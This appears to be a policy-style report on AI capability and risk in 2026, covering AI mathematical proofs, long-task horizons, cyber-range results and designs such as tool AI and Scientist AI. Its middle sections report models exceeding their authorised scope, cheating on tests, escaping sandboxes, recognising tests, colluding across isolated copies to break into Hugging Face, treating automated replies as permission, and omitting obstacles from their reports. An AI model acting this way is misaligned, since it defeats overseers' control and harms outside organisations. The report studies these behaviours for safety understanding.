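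The originality of this work seems to vary. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that the quasi-Riemann proof uses many ideas people had "toyed with" but had not put together. Ye found much the same in the August paper. But Keating's first impression of the full Riemann proof was that it is completely different. The distinction may not matter much in practice, since a system that could combine every half-forgotten idea in medicine would be very valuable even if it never produced a new one.

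Mathematicians disagree about how much they have gained. The Association for Human Mathematics protested against presenting such work as an advance for the discipline, and other researchers accused the group of protecting the profession's own interests. Tao had said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require new mathematics. A correct proof would settle the question and support the many theorems that assume the hypothesis, even if nobody understood it. But mathematicians would gain the new mathematics only if they could learn it from the proof and use it elsewhere.

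### An enzyme and a medicine

Discoveries in biology are harder to check, and it is harder to tell who deserves credit for them. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped find a new enzyme system, in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. According to *The New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The enzyme system may be real and important whoever is right, but to judge what Claude added, an outsider would need to see what the group told it and what it then worked out.

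Medicines take longer to test. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein and design rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a twelve-week trial in 71 patients. Over the trial, the volume of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 on a placebo.

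This is encouraging because AI contributed to both the biological idea and the molecule. But the groups were small and their margins of error overlapped. Across all doses, only 54 patients took the drug, far too few to reveal rare side effects.

### Planning over hours and days

Long tasks test planning because a system has to order its steps, notice mistakes and recover from them. The best-known measure of how well AI systems handle such tasks is the time horizon developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to show how its chance of success falls as the human completion time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the system a 50% chance of success. The system itself may take more or less time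 than that.

Suppose a system's horizon is 16 hours, and its odds of success fall by a factor of 1.8 each time the length of the task doubles. It would succeed at 64% of eight-hour tasks and 36% of 32-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about three hours or less. A company that wanted to use the system for important work without supervision would care more about this three-hour limit than about the 16-hour horizon.

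GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A system that good succeeds at most of the tasks, so its estimated horizon depends on the few longest ones. If there were only five of these and the system had a 50% chance of completing each, it would complete four or more about 19% of the time by luck, and METR would overestimate its horizon. Progress could still be very rapid despite this limit on measurement.

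METR's tasks also have clear instructions and success criteria, which much real work lacks. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on something closer to real research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving them two questions from unpublished machine learning work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with another company's model ended similarly.

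Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and people who have answered a question themselves may judge someone else's answer harshly, though they are also best placed to notice a weak one. The agents evidently struggled to find an answer that experts would accept, rather than with the engineering, and no test program could measure their progress toward such an answer as they worked.

Planning also depends on forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench contest scores forecasters by the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. In October 2025, after adjusting for question difficulty, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record) scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101. A straight-line projection had the models matching superforecasters around the end of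 2026. Matching them would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predict that machines won't do meaningfully better than trained people.

People have had trouble forecasting AI progress. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One surprise is a reason to be careful with confident statements about what AI won't do next year, though it doesn't prove the 10% wrong, since events with that probability should happen one time in ten.

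### From code to products

AI agents do the most unsupervised work in software, but the gains shrink before they reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) adds that downloads did not rise to match.

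The speed-up formula from earlier in the report gives a rough idea of why. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases came only 1.3 times as often, coding would make up about 36% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise the release rate by only about 56%. This estimate treats more coding activity as faster coding, which may overstate the speed-up because some of the extra code may be of little use. Coding's share of the work could also change as agents learn to test software and decide what to build.

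In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company found no sustained doubling of its research pace, but none was likely. Even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. By the same calculation, a doubling would require AI to take over at least half of the work. The finding is therefore weak evidence against the intelligence explosion that some people expect, which depends on AI doing nearly all of the research. It does show that AI can take over a large share of the work before the pace increases much.

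Laboratories that run themselves would speed up the physical part of the work. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) described one at Berkeley in which robots mixed and heated powders while software planned the recipes and interpreted the results. The paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. Part of the trouble was the software that identified the products, which could mistake a known compound for a new one.

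### Where answers are cheap to check

The results so far fit the idea that AI helps most where people can check its answers quickly and safely. The proof-checking software Lean accepts or rejects a proof within hours or days, at no risk to anyone. A clinical trial takes months to show whether a medicine works, and a company may wait longer to learn whether customers want its product.

AI's success in mathematics may be due to easy checking, but it could also come from avoiding slow steps in the physical world, since mathematics needs no materials, patients or customers. The study by Kirgis and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations, because its agents worked entirely on computers and still fell short when the standard was expert judgement. The Berkeley laboratory also suggests that checking matters, since its robots moved quickly but it was weak at recognising what they had made.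 Medicine has the opposite difficulty, because trials provide a good check but take a long time.

Publicity also exaggerates the pattern. A company can announce a formal proof the day after finding it and expect confirmation within a week, while it might take years to confirm that a business plan is good. We can't calculate a success rate from the 722 manuscripts unless OpenAI also reports how many problems its model tried.

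It is uncertain how much this reveals about far more capable systems. The Riemann proof supports the premise that ability beyond the human level is possible, at least in mathematics, because Claude proposed a method that surprised a specialist who had spent years preparing for the problem. Progress was also fast, with exactly six months between the Erdős result and the Riemann announcement. Better systems may learn to judge their own work where no program can check it, and the wider gains would then come quickly. Williams considers another possibility, that the intelligence needed for such proofs doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. AI might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

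Bostrom's *Superintelligence* used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a harmless-sounding goal. In his scenario, people ask an agent to prove the hypothesis, and it turns the solar system into computers to get more processing power. Yudkowsky wrote after the announcement that the problem had been "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Claude needed no such resources, so solving the problem did not require the kind of machine Bostrom imagined. But a mathematician guided Claude for six weeks, whereas Bostrom's agent pursues the proof on its own and is too powerful for anyone to stop.

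## Whether danger has grown with capability so far

Newer AI models can do more harm than the ones they replaced, especially to computer networks. It is much less clear whether they are also more likely to do things nobody asked for. OpenAI treats misuse and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to a severe cyberattack, and a company can make unauthorised action less likely while the risk from misuse grows.

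### Breaking into computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its hardest tests are ranges, simulated networks in which a model starts with limited access and has to take control without help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

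A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 out of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The improvement could be luck, because if the two versions were equally good and their nine combined successes were split at random, the newer one would get six or more about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done.

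The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December AISI announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is unlikely to be luck, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed in all 12 runs less than 5% of the time.

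The attack is also getting faster and cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that it took a median of about 43 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and 15 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Zero Energy differed from real networks. The range had automated protection, but nobody was watching it or responding to the attack. It was small, it had no real users, and AISI had turned off some of the security features in Windows. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to reach first. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or get past a capable security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he added that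 the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones.

These caveats limit what we can conclude from the result about the danger today. They matter less for the trend, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages and still failed.

The security company Irregular tests models by having them attack current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, but that neither solved any of the most difficult ones.

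So far the most capable models belong to companies that can restrict their use, but nobody can restrict an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open models did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If this shorter gap also held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, an open model with similar skills would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability.

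### The same skills in defence

AISI's engineers used several models to test the security of their own research platform. For less than £150, one model found a five-step attack that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. AISI says a routine review would probably have missed it. The UK Government has also given teams access to frontier models to look for weaknesses in code that departments publish.

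Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find bugs in its Firefox browser. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, says each round has left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Claude Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's score on Mozilla's measures of bug discovery, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An attacker with last year's model will therefore find much less to exploit in an up-to-date copy of Firefox. But every new model has found bugs that the previous one missed, so users' safety depends heavily on whether defenders or attackers get each new model first.

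Defenders also have to install the repairs, and Haigh advises organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours rather than days. An organisation that takes five days gives an attacker time for nearly eight attacks as long as GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed on Zero Energy, even if the attacker runs them one after another. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack has already disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, parts of whose online service were down for days.

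### Persuasion and laboratory work

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments, with almost 19,000 conversations, in which AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose the topic, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

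AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system that had to write at human speed and length. Fraudsters can use this advantage as easily as charities can. The experiments compare AI with people, so they measure how persuasive AI had become by mid-2026 but don't show whether each model is more persuasive than the last.

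In biology, the best models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. These tests don't measure the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from language models. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

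Those percentages amount to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. Even if the models had doubled such a low success rate, a trial of this size would more likely than not have found no significant difference. The trial is still evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could guide most beginners through such work. Those models are now more than a year old, and a trial with current ones might come out differently.

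Experts may be getting more help from AI models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi cites an exercise in which Anthropic gave teams of specialists 16 hours to work on a problem with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Graders' estimates are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but these suggest that the models' ability to speed up expert work is improving faster than their judgement.

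### How often models overstep

Four tests from 2026 show how often successive models did something they weren't supposed to do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) and The Decoder describe the two that AISI ran. The figures for OpenAI's test come from Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Anthropic ran the fourth test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off from other systems.

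| Test | What counted as overstepping | Rate, oldest model first |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's attack simulation | Completing an attack outside the scope of the task | GPT-5.5: 0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3%; GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |
| AISI's hacking tasks | Cheating | GPT-5.4: 14.1%; GPT-5.5: 11.4%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6% |
| OpenAI's target test | Going beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48%; GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
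| Anthropic's weakened sandbox | Using files or passwords from outside the sandbox | Mythos 5: 39%; Mythos 5.1: 21%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

The rate rises steeply in the first test, stays about level in the second and falls sharply in the other two.

AISI asked each model to carry out a security test in a simulation and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra deceived simulated software developers and tampered with simulated software outside the test. It occasionally did so even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, so unclear wording can't fully explain this behavior.

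The rates also depend on skill as well as inclination, because AISI counted completed attacks. Suppose GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally inclined to attack, and each tried in 40% of runs. If Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in about 16%, their completion rates would be the 29.2% and 6.3% that AISI found. Astra does seem to have been more inclined to attack, since AISI also saw more unsanctioned activity of several kinds from it, but the difference in inclination is probably smaller than the gap in completion rates suggests.

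Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is better than attacking without asking, but it protects people only if the model waits for a real answer.

OpenAI built its target test after agents of GPT-5.6 Sol's generation had broken into another company's systems, so it knew which failure to train against. Astra's perfect score is good evidence that OpenAI reduced that failure, but weaker evidence about related ones. Even no failures in 100 runs would be consistent with a true failure rate of 3%. OpenAI also had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol do more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra caused about half as many warnings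 of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result may be the better guide to everyday use, because ordinary coding is closer than a hacking exercise to what most customers do.

**Cheating.** AISI's hacking tasks require a model to break into a system within set rules. All five models in its study tried to get around the rules. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The differences between the three OpenAI models are small enough to be chance, so there is no sign in this study that cheating rises with capability.

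Anthropic's sandbox figures are the strongest evidence of improvement, because they cover three successive models and more than 1,800 scenarios. In most of them, a model could succeed only by escaping the sandbox, so a low escape rate means that it usually gave up instead.

However, Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. If it suspected a test in 92% of the scenarios and never escaped in those, it could still escape 39% of the time when it took a situation to be real and score 3.1% overall. This is an extreme case, but the test can't rule out a milder version. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it also relies on monitoring, outside testers and studies of the model's internal workings.

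Even a real fall in the rate may not reduce the number of escapes. A drop from 39% to 3.1% is a factor of about 12.6, so if people ran 13 times as many agents in similar situations, slightly more would escape than before. A more capable agent could also do more damage in each escape.

### Incidents in 2026

In December 2025 AISI published a review of two years of testing. AISI had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy under tightly controlled conditions, but no harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AI agents broke into real organisations in summer 2026.

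The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Agents in one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

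That motive fits the theory that a system will pursue a proxy, here a score, by means its makers never intended. This explanation doesn't require the agents to have wanted power or wished anyone harm. The coordination is more worrying than the motive because it adds to the earlier concern that people can't rely on copies of a model to police one another.

Anthropic found four incidents involving Claude models. In each, the testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then scanned a large set of transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million that might have involved internet access. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. But if Claude tends to overlook certain kinds of misconduct in its own work, the review could have missed them.

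AISI also had an incident while comparing two ranges with seven models over 122 runs. This time it had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in these runs, and that nobody had told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. AISI is also studying why Claude Mythos 5 pursued an attack on outside software during its testing.

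Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public.

Models became more dangerous during 2026 in the sense that they became more able to break out of tests. Incidents like these would appear as capability grew even if models were no more inclined to break out. But most of the incidents began in hacking exercises, where people had asked the agents to attack something and had switched off the usual filters. The number of incidents therefore depends on how many such exercises companies run, how well they isolate them, and how hard they look for breakouts. These cases don't show how often such incidents happen in ordinary use, but they do show that testing can itself be dangerous.

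### A trend that changes direction

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off, and that the model had not quite met the bar.

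OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the company's finding that the model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

By OpenAI's account, GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra. Comparing just two of these models could suggest a trend in either direction. Successive models also differ in more than capability, because companies change the training data and try to fix the faults they found in the previous model. Looking only at released models would miss the worst result, which was the reason OpenAI held that model back.

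Thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because as models improve, tests become more misleading and keeping the models safe gets harder. That is plausible for a model that recognises tests more often. But it would be odd to count every steady score as a decline, because then only a large improvement could be reassuring.

### Consistent goals or erratic mistakes

The case for catastrophe assumes that a capable system would pursue a wrong goal persistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues, 2026) asks whether failures look like that, or whether models simply behave erratically. It separates a model's average error into two parts:

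average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts at the same task. A model with a consistent wrong goal should have high bias and little variance. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a shop wants an agent to keep 100 items in stock. Over many attempts the agent averages 104, with a standard deviation of 8. Bias contributes 4² = 16 to the error and variance contributes 8² = 64, so incoherence is 64/80, or 80%. An agent that always stocked 109 items would have about the same error but no incoherence.

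The study found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of a model's size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. This counts against the idea that persistent pursuit of a wrong goal comes automatically with capability, and suggests that accidents may be a bigger part of the problem than the theory implies.

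But the study measures differences between attempts, and a model can be erratic from one attempt to the next and still be purposeful within each. GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in fewer than a third of AISI's runs, so whether it attacked varied a great deal. In the runs where it did attack, it carried out a series of steps toward a single end, and its good behavior in most other runs would do little to reduce the harm from such an attack.

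Capable models can also help correct other models. Anthropic has reported that its automated researchers, AI systems that carry out alignment research, mitigated ten alignment failures. If that work keeps pace, greater capability could make models safer. The work helps most with known faults. AISI points out that a full assessment also has to find failures that no earlier model had, and calls this an urgent open question.

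### Developers' own ratings

OpenAI's ratings for cyber risk have risen quickly. It first treated a new model as "High" in February 2026, as a precaution, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra belonged in the top category, "Critical". It later concluded that the model was Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra is also Critical for cyber risk and is the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for the ability to improve AI.

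These ratings mostly concern what a model can do. Anthropic also rates the risk that a model will misbehave, and it still called that risk "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2. Taken at face value, the two companies' ratings suggest that models have become more able to cause harm but no more inclined to.

Each company chooses its own tests, sets its own thresholds and judges whether its model has crossed them. A high rating can oblige a company to add costly safeguards or delay a release, so companies have a reason to rate their models low. OpenAI's Critical rating is therefore more convincing than a low rating would be, though it may also help advertise the model to security professionals. The categories are also broad, so a model can become much more capable without its rating changing.

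Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds, which concerns how much the model speeds up AI research. Thezvi objects that METR had estimated, only days earlier, that AI was making such research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to three times. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, which thezvi considers close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. By the speed-up formula from earlier in the report, a factor of 1.9 means that AI has taken over at least 47% of the work, compared with the 26% that Anthropic reported for August. Either the share rose fast in the autumn or the two figures measure different things, and an outsider can't tell which from the ratings.

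## Whether the useful capability can be had without the dangerous one

Training can make a model misbehave less often, but the model keeps its dangerous skills and can still do harm if the training fails or someone misuses it. Some researchers would rather build systems that lack something a catastrophe requires, such as the means to act, a goal to pursue or knowledge of more than one subject. Each of these designs gives up some of the benefit, so whether one is worth building depends on how much is lost and on whether companies would accept the loss while their competitors did not.

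### Systems that answer but do not act

Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as a model for safe AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He complained that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, seemed to neglect the difference between such a "tool" and an agent.

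Karnofsky divides the work of both agents and tools into two steps. In the first, the program calculates which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. In the second, an agent carries out that action, while a tool shows the user the action, its probable results and the alternatives that also scored well. A programmer who can separate the steps can therefore turn an agent into a tool by replacing the second one. If the tool needs more data, it can recommend an experiment for people to run.

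Human supervision slows a system down. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, considers a trading program whose human supervisor accounts for half the time each decision takes. However fast the program becomes, it can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, so a firm that removes the supervisor has a large advantage. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the people at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, teams increasingly won because the person on the other side had made a mistake.

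Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest of 1,000 doses at which a compound works. If it can choose each test after seeing the previous result, it needs only ten tests, because each one halves the remaining range. If it has to choose all the tests in advance, it needs 999. An agent can similarly choose which examples to study and how long to think about them. Since an agent can also choose just to answer questions, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

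But the dose example only shows that a system needs feedback. A tool could suggest each of the ten tests and wait for a technician to approve and run it. The wait for approval hardly matters if a test takes a week, but it matters a great deal if a test takes a millisecond, as it may in trading or software. The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that agents will be useful, but expects most of the intelligence to come from very large models trained to predict existing data, which they can learn to do without acting.

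The first popular chatbots were close to Karnofsky's tool, since they wrote answers and people decided what to do with them. Turning one into an agent takes little more than a short program that passes its text to a computer's command line. The separation between tool and agent therefore depended on the software around the model, which companies had good reasons to change. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that companies want to build agents because their users want them, and that training a system to be more effective also tends to make it behave more like an agent.

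### When the plan is the danger

A program that only gives advice can still cause harm if people act on it. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may start a run that makes it fail. If developers reward a system for accurate forecasts, and it can predict how people will react, it may learn to make forecasts that cause their own fulfillment. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* called this the real danger of a system that only answers questions.

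Yudkowsky objected that telling a tool AI to "describe the consequences to the user" sounds safe only because the instruction is in English. A programmer would have to give the program a precise rule for choosing which of countless consequences to describe, and getting that rule right would take much the same skills as making an agent safe. He also argued that a plan powerful enough to be worth asking for is dangerous whoever carries it out.

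Suppose a health ministry asks an AI program for the plan most likely to end an epidemic within a month. The search will cover plans that involve lying to the public or taking over other people's computers, and it will reject them only if somebody specified that those things count against a plan. If officials follow the chosen plan without understanding every step, the program's inability to act makes little difference. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* similarly argues that, even for a system that only outputs plans, the difficulty lies in specifying a search for powerful plans that don't kill everyone. According to *Tools want to become agents*, the best plan may even be to put the system itself in charge, since it is often the most capable resource its owner has.

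In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that a system might understand the world far better than people do before it became good at gaining power. He said evolution shaped people to compete with one another and hardly at all to do science, while developers could train AI mainly for science instead. He also argued that lasting motives would be of little use in a system trained only to answer questions. Yudkowsky replied that the skills overlap too much, just as a machine that has only ever driven red cars is very close to being able to drive blue ones.

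He made an exception for mathematics. He thought people might well be able to build a superhuman theorem prover that was not an agent, and that if a machine-readable proof could save the world, researchers should switch to producing one. But he knew of no theorem whose proof would do that. The Riemann proof partly supports this exception, because mathematicians obtained a superhuman result in a form that a simple program can check and that can't hurt anyone. It doesn't show that the prover can be harmless, though, because the proof came from a version of Claude, a general model, and related models can break into computer networks.

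Karnofsky's proposal still has value, because a bad plan that nobody follows does no damage, and an adviser that people can ignore leaves them time to notice the mistake. This protection depends on how well they understand the advice, so it shrinks as the plans surpass anything people could have devised.

### Many bounded services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler questioned the need to put so much capability in one agent. He described instead a large collection of AI services, each doing a particular kind of task with limited time and resources. One service might propose molecules for a medicine, another might predict their side effects, and a third might look for faults in the trial plan. None of them would have the goal of getting the medicine approved.

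Drexler applies this to AI research too. Some services would design new systems, others would train or test them, and people would decide what to build. AI could then greatly speed up its own development without any single system trying to improve itself. People could also have services from different makers check one another's work, as long as the services could not coordinate on a false answer.

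Splitting a project among separate services makes it harder to coordinate. If a project has ten handovers, each with a 5% chance of losing something the next service needs, about 40% of projects will lose something. A coordinator that follows the whole project would prevent many of these losses. But an AI coordinator that can set tasks for all the other services starts to resemble the agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

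The industry has so far built only part of this. Developers limit each agent's time and permissions, and agents often use specialised programs. However, most of these agents are copies of a few general models rather than separate services trained for separate tasks. The boundaries between agents can also be weak. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages.

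Drexler doesn't claim that services would make agents impossible. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a forum comment, quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". The commenter thinks anyone who could build a safe general system, whether or not it was made of tools, could probably use the same methods to build an unsafe agent. This problem affects every approach to safety, so it is a weak reason to prefer a single agent.

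### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues propose the most developed design for a capable system without goals in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They say an agent has intelligence, ways of acting in the world, and goals. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have almost no ways of acting and no goals.

The original design combines a world model, which produces theories that might explain what people have observed, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Suppose many people in a town fall ill, and the system assigns a 70% probability to a contaminated well and 30% to a virus. If closing the well has a 90% chance of stopping the outbreak under the first theory and a 10% chance under the second, the system's answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, whether or not anyone will like it.

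*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) works the idea out in more detail, starting with the training data. Today's language models learn to continue text that people wrote, and may pick up human drives in doing so. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems. Scientist AI's training data would instead record most text as a claim that somebody made. If a newspaper printed that a well is safe, the data would state that the newspaper printed it on a certain date. The system, now called the Predictor, would have to estimate the probability of a separate statement, that the well is safe.

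A component called the Explainer proposes further statements that might account for the evidence, such as that the newspaper relied on an old test. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is and combines them into its answer. People can read the statements to get some idea of how the Predictor reached its answer.

Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it answers, so causing a bank run with a forecast would bring it no reward. The Predictor can still predict how people would react to a forecast. If several forecasts would each come true once published, a separate program chooses between them using rules that people wrote and can inspect.

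The Predictor also serves as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without that answer. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 1% without the answer and 2% with it. The odds of an accident then roughly double, so the system withholds the answer if the developers allow the odds to rise by no more than half.

**The safety argument**

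Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose all possible Predictors are grouped so that those in each group fit the training target equally well. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

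They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind would require many wrong answers that fit together, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the Predictor for its effects in the world. Both expectations are reasonable, but nobody has measured either number for a real system. If training favoured the dangerous Predictors for a reason the designers hadn't foreseen, C could be very large and the bound would guarantee little.

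The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, groups of Predictors that interact, or agents that people build on top of a Predictor, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. The last gap is serious because such an agent would be easy to build. Someone could ask the Predictor how likely each of 10,000 plans is to succeed and then follow the best one. This procedure would be a powerful planner even if every answer were honest and free of any goal.

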